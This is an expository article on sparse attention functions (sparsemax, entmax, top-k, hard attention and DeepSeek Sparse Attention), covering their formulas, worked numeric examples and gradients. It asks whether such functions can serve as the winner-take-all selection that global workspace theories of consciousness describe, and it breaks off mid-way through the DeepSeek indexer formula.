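# Sparsemax, entmax, top-k and hard attention as winner-take-all selection for a global workspace

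## What attention computes and what a global workspace selects

Attention is the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. For each position in a text, it assigns a weight to every position it can attend to and takes the weighted average of the information at those positions. Softmax, the usual function for computing the weights, gives every position a positive weight, however small. Several replacements (sparsemax, entmax, top-k attention and hard attention) can give unselected positions a weight of exactly zero.

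Global workspace theory is a theory of consciousness from psychology and neuroscience. Its proponents hold that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that a content becomes conscious when it wins entry to a shared channel of small capacity, from which it reaches the other processes. The channel does not carry the contents that lose. An attention function that can give inputs a weight of exactly zero therefore seems well suited to building a workspace into a neural network, or to judging whether a network already has one. Whether it is depends on what attention computes and what a workspace has to select.

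### Attention and the softmax formula

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, typically of thousands of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at a position, computes an update from it and adds the update back. Researchers call the running sum at a position the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, later layers can still use what an early layer wrote, unless one of them cancels it by adding an opposing vector.

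Most of the computation in a layer treats each position alone. Only attention carries information from one position to another. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run side by side with different learned parameters. Within a head, three learned matrices turn the residual stream at each position into three shorter vectors:

- a query, which determines what the position reads from elsewhere;
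- a key, which determines how strongly other positions' queries match this one;
- a value, which is the content the position passes on.

To compute the output for position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$ within reach. It divides by the square root of the key's length $d$, which keeps the scores from growing with the size of the vectors:

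$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the head uses the weights to average the values:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\, v_j$$

A last learned matrix maps $o_i$ back to full width, and the layer adds it to the residual stream at position $i$.

Suppose a query scores four positions at 4, 2, 0 and −3. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.39, 1 and 0.05, which add up to 63.04, so the weights come out at roughly 0.866, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.0008. The last position has almost no influence, but its value vector is still in the average. This holds for any finite scores. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, and dividing it by a finite positive sum leaves it positive. The ratio between two weights depends only on the gap between their scores:

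$$\frac{p_{ia}}{p_{ib}} = e^{s_{ia} - s_{ib}}$$

If two scores differ by 20, softmax gives the lower one about two billionths of the higher one's weight. Training can widen the gap, or an engineer can multiply all the scores by a large constant. Either way, the lower score's share shrinks exponentially without reaching zero.

In practice, zeros appear for two other reasons. Language models that generate text from left to right set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so that no token can attend to the tokens after it. These zeros depend only on a token's position, regardless of its content. Rounding also produces zeros. In 32-bit arithmetic, a position whose score is more than about 104 below the highest score gets a weight too small to store. This cutoff comes from the number format, not from the softmax function.

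The weights for one query sum to one, but they are not constrained by the weights for any other query. Two neighbouring positions can attend to the same ten tokens, with one putting nearly all its weight on the first token and the other on the ninth. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads, processing 1,000 tokens, computes about a million separate distributions. Replacing softmax with a function that yields exact zeros changes only the formula for $p_{ij}$, so the weights are still computed separately for each query.

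### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (Baars, Geld and Kozma, 2021) traces the theory to the puzzle that conscious thought is serial and very limited, while the nervous system that produces it is parallel, mostly unconscious and enormous in capacity. Baars took the term "global workspace" from artificial intelligence, where it meant a short-lived memory through which many specialised programs could work on a problem together. His central claim is that a perceptual content becomes conscious only when the brain broadcasts it widely to other processors, according to the summary in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020).

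The specialised processes generate far more than the workspace can hold, so their contents have to compete. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, illustrate the competition with binocular rivalry. When each eye sees a different image, the viewer's experience alternates between the two. Softmax attention, by contrast, returns half of each value when given only two equal scores. On Baars's account, a content needs positive feedback from the processes that receive it, as well as strength, to stay in the workspace. Some versions of the theory add another round of selection inside the workspace. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition*, describe this with Baars's theatre metaphor, in which modules compete for a place on the stage and a spotlight then picks out the part of the stage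 that becomes conscious.

Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache developed the psychological theory into a hypothesis about neurons, the global neuronal workspace. In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, Dehaene and Naccache (2001) proposed that a content becomes conscious when top-down attention amplifies the neurons that represent it into a coherent state across the whole brain. Neurons with long-range connections make this possible by linking distant areas directly. A content enters the workspace abruptly, in an event the proponents call ignition. Mashour and colleagues define it as the sudden, coherent and exclusive activation of the workspace neurons that code for the current content, while the remaining workspace neurons are inhibited.

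In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) simulated a network with four levels and two rival representations at each level. A very brief stimulus sent a pulse of activity up through the levels, and the pulse died away. When the stimulus lasted longer than a critical duration, the higher levels sent back enough activity to sustain the levels that had excited them, and the whole assembly kept firing for about 200 to 300 milliseconds. They then ran 100 trials with an identical 15-millisecond stimulus, close to the critical duration. The late burst of firing tended to be either absent or intense, so the trials fell into two clusters. During this sustained firing, called ignition, inhibition spread to the neurons coding for the rival representation. Activity from a rival stimulus that arrived at that moment still spread up through the lower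 levels, occasionally reaching the top, but it did not ignite.

The simulation shows that a network with feedback and mutual inhibition can select in this way, but recordings are needed to test whether brains do. Neuroscientists dispute the theory. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered test published in *Nature* that the theory's proponents helped to design, measured brain activity in 256 people. It found no general ignition in prefrontal cortex when a stimulus disappeared, and only limited information there about some of the features that participants saw. The results also challenged the rival integrated information theory. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to give a verdict, while workspace proponents published their own reading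 of the data.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on evidence for a workspace-like structure inside a language model, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) allow that the contents of a workspace can vary in intensity but hold that their presence should be all-or-nothing. A content gets in or stays out, depending on whether the workspace has room or competitors already occupy it. On this view, attention weights of 0.6 and 0.3 could be two intensities of contents that are both present. A weight of 0.0008 is harder to classify because softmax has no threshold below which a content counts as absent, so anyone who wants to describe its output in terms of presence and absence has to add one.

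### Five conditions

These accounts bundle together several demands that can come apart in an artificial network. It helps to separate five:

1. Exclusion: a losing content has no effect through the workspace.
2. A capacity limit: only so many contents can be in the workspace together, however strong their claims.
3. Shared selection: one choice of contents holds for the whole system.
4. Broadcast: the selected contents become available to many processes at once.
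5. All-or-none entry: a content enters abruptly, with no gradual passage from absent to present.

The list organizes different authors' claims. No single author proposes it as a definition, and a system that fails one of the conditions could still count as a workspace on some accounts.

Exclusion has the clearest support in the neuronal version, where ignition inhibits the rest of the workspace. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) defines attention as the selection of some information and the necessary exclusion of the rest. The words "through the workspace" matter because unconscious contents do affect behaviour by other routes. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) describe experiments in which people judged whether a number was larger than five, just after a masked number that they did not consciously see. The more similar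 the masked number was to the visible one, the more it sped up the response, and it even activated motor cortex. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a more awkward case from Baars, in which words in a channel that a listener is ignoring stay out of the workspace but can still affect the interpretation of an ambiguous word like "bank" in the conscious channel. A network could therefore meet the exclusion condition and still let losing content influence the output.

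Authors disagree most openly about capacity. In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and Naccache describe the human workspace as a bottleneck that can attend to one representation at a time, but also cite the usual estimate of three or four slots for working memory. Juliani and colleagues define the workspace as a common space of fixed capacity. Butlin and colleagues (2023), whose conditions Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reproduce, require only that the workspace have less capacity than the combined modules that feed it. This requirement limits information, which is weaker than limiting the number of contents. An ordinary softmax head arguably comes close to meeting it, since it compresses any number of value vectors into one, even though they all contribute.

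Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the capacity limit. They argue that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would still be conscious, and if anything would be "superconscious". Their own conditions still include competition for entry through a bottleneck. This is consistent, because a gate that admits everything above a threshold excludes the rest without capping how much gets in. But the thought experiment only concerns whether consciousness requires a small workspace. It leaves open whether a workspace with ten thousand places would still force the choices that produce rivalry, and the comparison with attention is about those choices.

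Published lists of workspace conditions rarely include shared selection separately, probably because a single workspace already implies it. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) summarised Baars's model as letting only one coalition of processors at a time send its outputs to the workspace. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with a pairwise architecture, in which modules communicate directly and never pool their information. Butlin and colleagues classify transformers as pairwise. For a transformer, the condition has to be stated separately because each query has its own weights.

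Accounts of the global workspace disagree about how widely its contents must be broadcast. Butlin and colleagues, like VanRullen and Kanai (2021), require that the contents reach every module. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require only that they reach "sufficiently many". They argue that adding one module that could send to the workspace but not receive from it would hardly end anyone's consciousness. That seems right, and the comparison with attention doesn't depend on whether a few modules are left out. It matters more whether the processes that do receive a broadcast all receive the same contents.

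All-or-none entry is specific to the neuronal version of the theory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that coherent action or efficient information processing requires this particular nonlinearity, and the conditions they quote from Butlin and colleagues do not mention it. Dehaene and Naccache, by contrast, propose a test for it in language models that can process images. The test raises an image's contrast in small steps and checks whether the workspace representation switches on at a threshold while activity in layers outside the workspace climbs smoothly. This separates all-or-none entry from exclusion. A gate could fully exclude everything below a threshold by giving it zero weight, yet give inputs above the threshold a weight that grows continuously from zero. An input could then enter with a weight of 0.001 and grow from there, which does not resemble the two clusters of trials in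 Dehaene and Changeux's simulation.

Sparsemax, entmax, top-k and hard attention all act on the weights that one transformer head computes for one query. A zero weight removes one value vector from that head's average for that query. This is at least a local form of exclusion, but the same value vector may carry a large weight for the next query or in the next head.

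## How sparsemax and entmax produce exact zeros

Softmax cannot return a zero because it takes the exponential of every score. Sparsemax and entmax instead each compute a threshold from the scores, subtract it, and set any negative result to zero. Nothing else in the attention head has to change, and the swap does not require retraining. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) describes replacing softmax with entmax in the final layers of a vision-language model without changing any of its learned parameters.

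### Sparsemax as a projection

*From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) defined sparsemax geometrically. For one query with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the possible outputs are all the lists of $n$ nonnegative weights that sum to one, a set called the probability simplex. The simplex is a line segment for two positions and a triangle for three. Each corner of the triangle gives one position all the weight, points along an edge divide the weight between two positions, and points in the interior, where softmax outputs always lie, give some weight to all three.

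Sparsemax treats the list of scores as a point in the same space and returns the closest point of the simplex:

$$\text{sparsemax}(s) = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \lVert p - s \rVert^2$$

Scores can be any real numbers, so the score vector usually lies outside the simplex. The closest point in the simplex is then often on an edge or at a corner, where some weights are exactly zero.

Finding the closest point takes no search. The solution always has the form

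$$p_j = \max(0,\; s_j - \tau)$$

with a single threshold $\tau$ for the whole list, chosen so that the weights sum to one. The only difficulty is that $\tau$ depends on which positions end up above it. This set is the support, the positions that receive a weight above zero. Sorting the scores solves the problem:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge s_{(n)}$.
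2. Find the support size $k$, the largest number for which $1 + k\,s_{(k)} > s_{(1)} + \dots + s_{(k)}$.
3. Compute the threshold, $\tau = (s_{(1)} + \dots + s_{(k)} - 1)/k$.
4. Subtract $\tau$ from every score and replace negative results with zero.

Suppose the scores are 2, 1.5, 0.5 and −1. The test in step 2 passes for $k = 1$, because $3 > 2$, and for $k = 2$, because $4 > 3.5$. It fails for $k = 3$, because $2.5 < 4$, and also for $k = 4$. So the support has two members, the threshold is $(3.5 - 1)/2 = 1.25$, and the weights are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0.

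Equivalently, a position enters the support if the gaps between its score and each higher score add up to less than 1. The second position enters because it trails the first by only 0.5. The third stays out because it trails the first by 1.5 and the second by 1, a total of 2.5. The positions compete, because each one's weight depends on the other scores as well as its own. The same score of 0.5 would take all the weight if every other position scored −1.

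Only the differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the weights. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, regard this as a drawback. Sparsemax gives the weights (0, 1) for the scores (0, 1) and also for (100, 101), where they would prefer something closer to an even split. It matters more for a comparison with the global workspace that the weights must sum to one, so the highest-scoring position always gets a positive weight, however poorly it matches the query. In Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, a stimulus that was too brief died away without ignition. A sparsemax head can only imitate that outcome by attending to a position whose value vector is close to zero.

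### From sparsemax to entmax

Sparsemax and softmax look unrelated, but Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, placed them in one family, which they named entmax. A parameter $\alpha$ picks out the member, and for $\alpha > 1$ the weights are

$$p_j = \max\bigl(0,\; (\alpha - 1)s_j - \tau\bigr)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

where $\tau$ is again the one threshold that makes the weights sum to one. Any position with a score at or below $\tau/(\alpha - 1)$ gets exactly zero. Setting $\alpha = 2$ gives sparsemax, and letting $\alpha$ approach 1 gives softmax.

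The 1.5-entmax function, halfway between softmax and sparsemax, halves the scores, subtracts a threshold, clips negative results to zero and squares the rest. In the example, the halved scores are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and −0.5, and the threshold is about 0.181. Subtracting it leaves 0.819, 0.569, 0.069 and a negative number. The squares of the first three are their weights, and the fourth position gets a weight of exactly zero because its negative result is clipped.

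| Score | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.532 | 0.671 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.323 | 0.324 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.005 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.026 | 0 | 0 |

In terms of the original scores, the cutoff is about 0.36 for 1.5-entmax and 1.25 for sparsemax. The third position scores 0.5, so it contributes half a percent of the average under 1.5-entmax and nothing under sparsemax.

Peters and colleagues arrived at the formula by asking what softmax and sparsemax each maximize. Both choose the weights that make the following sum as large as possible:

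$$\sum_j p_j s_j + H_\alpha(p)$$

The first term is largest when all the weight sits on the highest score. The second, called the regularizer, is an entropy: a measure of how evenly the weight is spread. It is largest when all the weights are equal, so the output is a compromise between concentrating and spreading. Entmax uses a family of entropies due to the physicist Constantino Tsallis:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha - 1)} \sum_j \left(p_j - p_j^{\alpha}\right)$$

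As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the Tsallis entropy becomes the Shannon entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, and softmax gives the weights that maximize the sum of expected score and entropy. At $\alpha = 2$, the entropy is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \sum_j p_j^2)$. Maximizing the sum is then the same as minimizing the squared distance between weights and scores, which is the projection that defines sparsemax.

Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, traced the exact zeros to the slope of the entropy at zero weight. Moving a little weight to a low-scoring position that has none raises the entropy but lowers the weighted average score. With Shannon entropy, the slope at zero is infinite, so a small enough amount of weight always adds more entropy than it loses in score, and softmax gives every position some weight. With Tsallis entropy and any $\alpha$ above 1, the slope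 at zero is finite, $1/(\alpha(\alpha - 1))$. If a position's score is low enough, the gain in entropy is smaller than the loss in score, and the best weight for that position is exactly zero.

Other regularizers produce different patterns of zeros. Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, added a penalty on differences between neighbouring weights. The resulting function, fusedmax, tends to give stretches of adjacent words the same weight.

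### Computing the threshold

For sparsemax the equation for $\tau$ is linear once the support is known, and for 1.5-entmax it is quadratic, so sorting the scores leads to an exact answer in both cases. Other values of $\alpha$ generally need a numerical search. The search is easy to set up, because the sum of the weights falls steadily as the threshold rises, and because the threshold must lie in a known range:

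$$(\alpha - 1)s_{\max} - 1 \;\le\; \tau \;\le\; (\alpha - 1)s_{\max} - n^{1-\alpha}$$

The threshold is at the lower end when one position takes all the weight and at the upper end when all $n$ scores are equal.

The simplest method, bisection, tries the middle of the range and discards the half that cannot contain the threshold, which halves the largest possible error at each step. For 1.5-entmax on the four example scores, the range runs from 0 to 0.5. A threshold of 0.25 gives weights that sum to 0.81, less than the required 1, so the true threshold is lower. Trying 0.125 gives a sum of 1.17, and trying 0.1875 gives 0.98.

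This is slow on the graphics processors that train large models, because each step reads the scores again. *AdaSplash* (Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins, 2025) combines bisection with a method that also uses the slope and curvature of the sum, and reaches machine precision in 3 steps, compared with 23 for bisection alone. *AdaSplash-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) starts from a coarse histogram of the scores and typically needs only one or two more steps.

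Both programs still find a separate threshold for every query, so the cutoff of 1.25 in the example applies only to one query in one head.

### Learning alpha for each head

Since $\alpha$ affects how readily a head excludes positions, someone has to choose it. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, left the choice to training. They put entmax into every attention head of a transformer for translation and gave each head its own value:

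$$\alpha = 1 + \text{sigmoid}(a)$$

Here $a$ is a learned parameter, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Each head can therefore learn any setting strictly between softmax and sparsemax. The model had six layers with eight heads for each of three kinds of attention: within the source sentence, within the translation so far, and from the translation to the source. This adds 144 parameters in total, a negligible number.

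Training adjusts a parameter by computing how a small change in it would alter the output. For $\alpha$ this is not obvious, because changing $\alpha$ also moves the threshold. Correia and colleagues derived the answer for $\alpha > 1$:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial \alpha} = \frac{p_i - q_i}{(\alpha - 1)^2} + \frac{h_i - q_i \sum_j h_j}{\alpha - 1}$$

where $h_i = -p_i \log p_i$, and $q_i$ is $p_i^{2-\alpha}$ divided by the sum of that quantity over the support. Positions outside the support have $q_i = h_i = 0$. In the four-score example at $\alpha = 1.5$, the derivatives are about 0.23, −0.05, −0.18 and 0. Raising $\alpha$ slightly thus moves weight to the leader, mostly from the third position, which barely has any left to lose. At $\alpha \approx 1.54$ it drops out altogether.

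The α values started out random, and most fell towards softmax at first. After about a thousand training steps, some began to rise. The value for one head in the second layer dropped to about 1.3 and then climbed to nearly 2. By the end of training, the heads that read the source sentence had split into two groups, one close to sparsemax and the other between softmax and 1.5-entmax. The heads for each of the other two kinds of attention formed a single cluster.

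Correia and colleagues also counted how many tokens received a non-zero weight, because a network can make attention sparser or denser by rescaling its scores, whatever the value of $\alpha$. A prominent group of heads gave every token some weight, even though training could have made every head sparse. They suggest that a transformer with only sparse heads may be suboptimal, and speculate that heads reading the unfinished translation stay dense because they have fewer tokens to read. These were small translation models, so the result may not carry over to current language models.

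### When one position takes everything

A workspace that holds one content at a time would need a single winner. Entmax produces one under a condition that takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the highest-scoring position has a weight of 1. Then $(\alpha - 1)s_{(1)} - \tau = 1$, so the threshold is

$$\tau = (\alpha - 1)s_{(1)} - 1$$

The runner-up has a weight of zero only if $(\alpha - 1)s_{(2)}$ is no higher than this threshold. Substituting for $\tau$ and rearranging gives

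$$s_{(1)} - s_{(2)} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}$$

If the runner-up gets no weight, neither does any position below it. The top position gets all the weight once its lead over the runner-up reaches 1 for sparsemax or 2 for 1.5-entmax. Martins and Astudillo proved this condition for sparsemax, and Blondel and colleagues proved it for the whole family. They also showed that the required lead grows without limit as $\alpha$ falls towards 1, which is why softmax never gives all the weight to one position, and that it shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ rises. The function then approaches argmax, which gives all the weight to the top score however small its lead.

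In the example, the leader is only 0.5 ahead. All four positions have some weight until $\alpha$ reaches about 1.29, three do until about 1.54, and two do until $\alpha = 3$, when the leader gets all the weight. Correia and colleagues' heads keep $\alpha$ below 2, but they can get the same result by learning larger scores. Doubling every score doubles the lead to 1, which is enough for sparsemax to return a single winner. Laha and colleagues built this scaling into a variant called sparsegen, which divides the scores by $1 - \lambda$ before applying sparsemax and so reduces the required lead to $1 - \lambda$.

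Under sparsemax, a position whose score is at least 1 higher than every rival's gets all the weight, whether it has ten rivals or ten million. Under softmax, the lead needed to get even most of the weight grows with the logarithm of the number of positions, as Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) proved in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*. By their formula, a leader has to be about 13.8 ahead to keep 99% of the weight against 9,999 rivals with equal scores.

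### When every position gets the same weight

If all $n$ scores are equal, the leads in the support test are all zero, so every position passes and receives a weight of $1/n$, as it would under softmax. A sparsemax head whose query matches 1,000 tokens equally well averages all 1,000 value vectors, with a weight of 0.001 on each.

Vasylenko and colleagues worked out the intermediate case, in which $k$ positions tie for the top score and the rest tie for a lower one. The leaders share all the weight equally, and the others get zero, once the gap between the two scores is at least

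$$\frac{1}{(\alpha - 1)\,k^{\alpha - 1}}$$

With $k = 1$, this is the condition for a single winner. For sparsemax, the required lead simplifies to $1/k$, so if 100 leaders are tied, they need a lead of only 0.01 to ensure that every other entry gets zero weight. The formula does not limit $k$, the number of tied leaders.

Exact sparsity therefore allows a single winner but does not set a capacity limit. The number of winners depends on how close the scores are. If the scores fell in even steps of 0.01, sparsemax would admit at most 14 positions. That limit applies only to scores with that spacing, and another query can produce a tie.

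A high proportion of zeros can also mislead, because many nonzero weights can remain when the input is long. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on processing health records, reports that 98.3 to 99.5% of the weights were zero when a two-layer transformer used 1.5-entmax or sparsemax. At 99%, a query over 10,000 tokens would still give nonzero weight to 100 of them.

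Long inputs can cause the opposite problem. The range of scores tends to widen as the number of positions grows, so a fixed $\alpha$ can exclude positions that matter. Vasylenko and colleagues multiply the scores by a learned factor that depends on the input length, the head and the query. This gives the model more control over how many positions win, but again separately for each query.

Positions also enter the support gradually. For two positions with scores $t$ and 0, sparsemax gives the first a weight of $(t + 1)/2$, which rises linearly from 0 to 1 as $t$ goes from −1 to 1. In the four-score example, the third position would enter when its score passed 1.25, and at 1.3 its weight would be only 0.033. Entry is even more gradual with 1.5-entmax, because squaring makes small weights smaller. Neither function has the all-or-none entry that Dehaene and Naccache expect of a workspace.

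### Gradients outside the support

The Jacobian of sparsemax, the table of how much each weight changes when each score changes, is unusually simple. Writing $S$ for the support and $|S|$ for its size, Martins and Astudillo found

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} 1 - \frac{1}{|S|} & \text{if } i = j \text{ and } i \in S \\ -\frac{1}{|S|} & \text{if } i \ne j \text{ and both are in } S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

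In the example, $|S| = 2$, so raising the top score by 0.1 adds 0.05 to its weight and subtracts 0.05 from the second position's weight. Raising the third score from 0.5 to any value up to 1.25 changes none of the weights, and neither does lowering the fourth score by any amount. Where the support changes, the function has a kink and no derivative, but training can use the derivative from either side.

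Softmax has no such flat region. Its Jacobian is $p_i(1 - p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_i p_j$ elsewhere. With at least two positions, every weight is strictly between 0 and 1, so every entry is non-zero. Raising the third score by 0.1 lowers the leader's weight by about 0.006. Vasylenko and colleagues proved that adding a position with any finite score lowers all the existing softmax weights, whereas entmax leaves them unchanged if the new score is low enough.

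The flat region has a drawback during training. A network learns by gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each quantity would alter the network's error and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. A small change in the score of a position outside the support alters no weight, so the score gets no gradient. The position's value vector gets none from this query either, because its weight in the average is zero. When computing gradients, AdaSplash-2 (Gonçalves and colleagues) saves time by skipping blocks of positions where all the weights are zero.

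Suppose the head has wrongly excluded a position whose content would have reduced the error. With softmax, the position would have a small weight, and a gradient proportional to that weight would raise its score slightly. With sparsemax, the score receives no gradient through that head for that query. The exclusion need not be permanent, since the same position may be in the support for other queries and in other heads. The matrices that produce queries and keys are also shared across positions, so learning from other query-key pairs can raise the score back above the threshold, though only as a side effect.

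Peters and colleagues extended the Jacobian to all of entmax. Let $u_i = p_i^{2-\alpha}$ for positions in the support and $u_i = 0$ for the rest. Then

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j} = u_i\,\delta_{ij} - \frac{u_i u_j}{\sum_l u_l}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the softmax Jacobian, and with $\alpha = 2$ it is the sparsemax one. Positions outside the support get no gradient for any $\alpha$ above 1. The difference lies inside the support, where sparsemax ignores the sizes of the weights. Its Jacobian is identical for the outputs (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), even though the first is a near-certain choice and the second a tie. Peters and colleagues suggest that other values of $\alpha$ may give more informative gradients for this reason.

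When there is only one winner, its score receives no gradient either. With $|S| = 1$, the sparsemax formula gives $1 - 1/1 = 0$, and the entmax formula also gives 0. The winner's value vector still receives a gradient, so the network can improve what that position passes on, but no score receives one for that query in that head. Sparsemax and entmax avoid this problem only while at least two positions share the weight. Argmax has a zero gradient almost everywhere and jumps where the highest-scoring position changes. Niculae and Blondel reject it as an attention function because gradient descent cannot work with it.

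## How top-k and hard attention limit the number of winners

With entmax, the number of winners depends on how close the scores are. Top-k attention fixes the number in advance. For each query, it finds the set $T$ of the $k$ highest-scoring positions and applies softmax to those scores alone:

$$p_j = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{l \in T} e^{s_l}} & \text{if } j \in T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

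Hard attention puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, so it is top-k attention with $k = 1$. For the four scores used earlier, the weights are:

| Score | Sparsemax | Top-3 | Top-2 | Hard attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.547 | 0.622 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.331 | 0.378 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.122 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-2 and sparsemax select the same two winners for these scores, but they can differ for others. If the top score rises from 2 to 5, sparsemax gives that position all the weight, while top-2 still gives the second position about 0.029. If the scores are 2, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, sparsemax keeps all four positions, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Top-2 drops the third position even though its score is only 0.2 below the highest.

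For a single query in a single head, top-k sets a limit on the number of winners that entmax doesn't have. If 1,000 positions tie, top-2 still selects only two, using an arbitrary rule to break the tie.

Top-k attention always selects $k$ positions, even when none of them matches the query well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a way for a head to pass on almost nothing in this case. Each head learns an extra number $z'$, called an attention sink, and adds $e^{z'}$ to the denominator of the softmax. The weights on real positions then sum to less than one, and their total can be close to zero. The selected positions still have positive weights.

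Entry is also more abrupt than with sparsemax. In the example, raising the third score has no effect under top-2 until it passes 1.5. The third position's weight then jumps from 0 to about 0.38 and the second position's weight drops to 0, so one content displaces another, as in binocular rivalry. The jump is smaller when the highest score is further ahead. With a lead of 10, the third position enters with a weight of about 0.00005. The weights also depend only on the current scores, so the third position drops out again as soon as its score falls below 1.5. Top-k lacks the kind of feedback that sustained the winner in Dehaene and Changeux's simulation.

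### Training through a discrete choice

Among the $k$ survivors, gradients work as they do in ordinary softmax. Scores outside that set get no gradient, as with entmax. But an entmax weight grows from zero once its score crosses the threshold, whereas the top-k output jumps when the set of survivors changes, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump. *HyScale* (2026), a paper on training such models, describes the selection as piecewise constant in the scores. With hard attention, even the winner's score gets no gradient.

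An early remedy was to make the choice random. In 2015, Kelvin Xu and colleagues trained a network to write captions for images, and in one version it sampled a single region of the image for each word. A sampled choice has no useful derivative, but the probability of making it does. Let $J$ be the sampled position, $p$ the softmax weights that serve as probabilities, and $R$ a measure of how good the output was. Then

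$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_i}\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R\,(\mathbf{1}[i = J] - p_i)\bigr]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i = J]$ is 1 for the sampled position and 0 for the others. This is the score-function gradient. In the four-score example, the third position has a probability of 0.119. If the network samples it and $R = 1$, the update pushes its score up in proportion to 0.881 and pushes the other three down in proportion to their probabilities. Every position gets a signal, and the signal is right on average. A single sample is very noisy, though, because the network never finds out what the other choices would have produced. Subtracting a running average of past values of $R$ reduces the noise without removing it.

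A second approach, called a straight-through estimator, uses a hard choice to compute the output and a soft one to compute the gradient. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) applies it to small modules added to a model to fine-tune it. The forward pass multiplies each candidate by its entry in a mask of zeros and ones. The backward pass differentiates a soft mask instead, equal to $k$ times the softmax of the scores. With $k = 2$ and the four example scores, the hard mask is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the soft one is about (1.06, 0.65, 0.24, 0.05). All four scores get a gradient, but it comes from the soft mask, which the network did not use to compute its output.

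*UNIQUE* (2026) applies a similar idea to attention over blocks of tokens, and concentrates the gradient on blocks whose scores are near the cutoff for selection. It sets the cutoff midway between the $k$-th and the next highest score, and gives each block a mask value that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the cutoff. In the example with $k = 2$, the cutoff is 1. The second and third scores, each 0.5 away, get the steepest slope, and the score of −1 gets almost none. However, blocks below the cutoff keep some weight during most of training. The method restores exact zeros by switching to a hard mask, which it can also do for the last few steps of training.

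*SAS* (2026) tested how much the missing gradient matters by comparing two ways of training a block selector. In the first, only the selected blocks took part in attention, so an unselected block's score changed only as a side effect of changes to the others. In the second, every block took part and got a gradient based on its own content. The first method started worse but gradually caught up, and this held across model sizes and selection budgets. In that setting, wrongly excluding blocks seems to have slowed learning without worsening the final result.

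*Long Context Pre-Training with Lighthouse Attention* (2026) passes no gradient through the selection. The rest of the network learns to produce content that is useful when selected. The paper argues that this avoids known failures of learned selectors, such as scores that drift away from the attention they are supposed to guide.

### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

The design that large language models have adopted most widely trains the selector separately, on its own objective. DeepSeek introduced it as DeepSeek Sparse Attention and described it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). For a query at token $t$, each layer goes through four steps:

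1. A small component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token $s$.
2. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest index scores.
3. All the attention heads in the layer receive this same set of tokens.
4. Each head computes its own query-key scores for the 2,048 tokens, applies softmax and averages their values.

The index score is

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}\bigl(q^I_{t,j} \cdot k^I_s\bigr)$$

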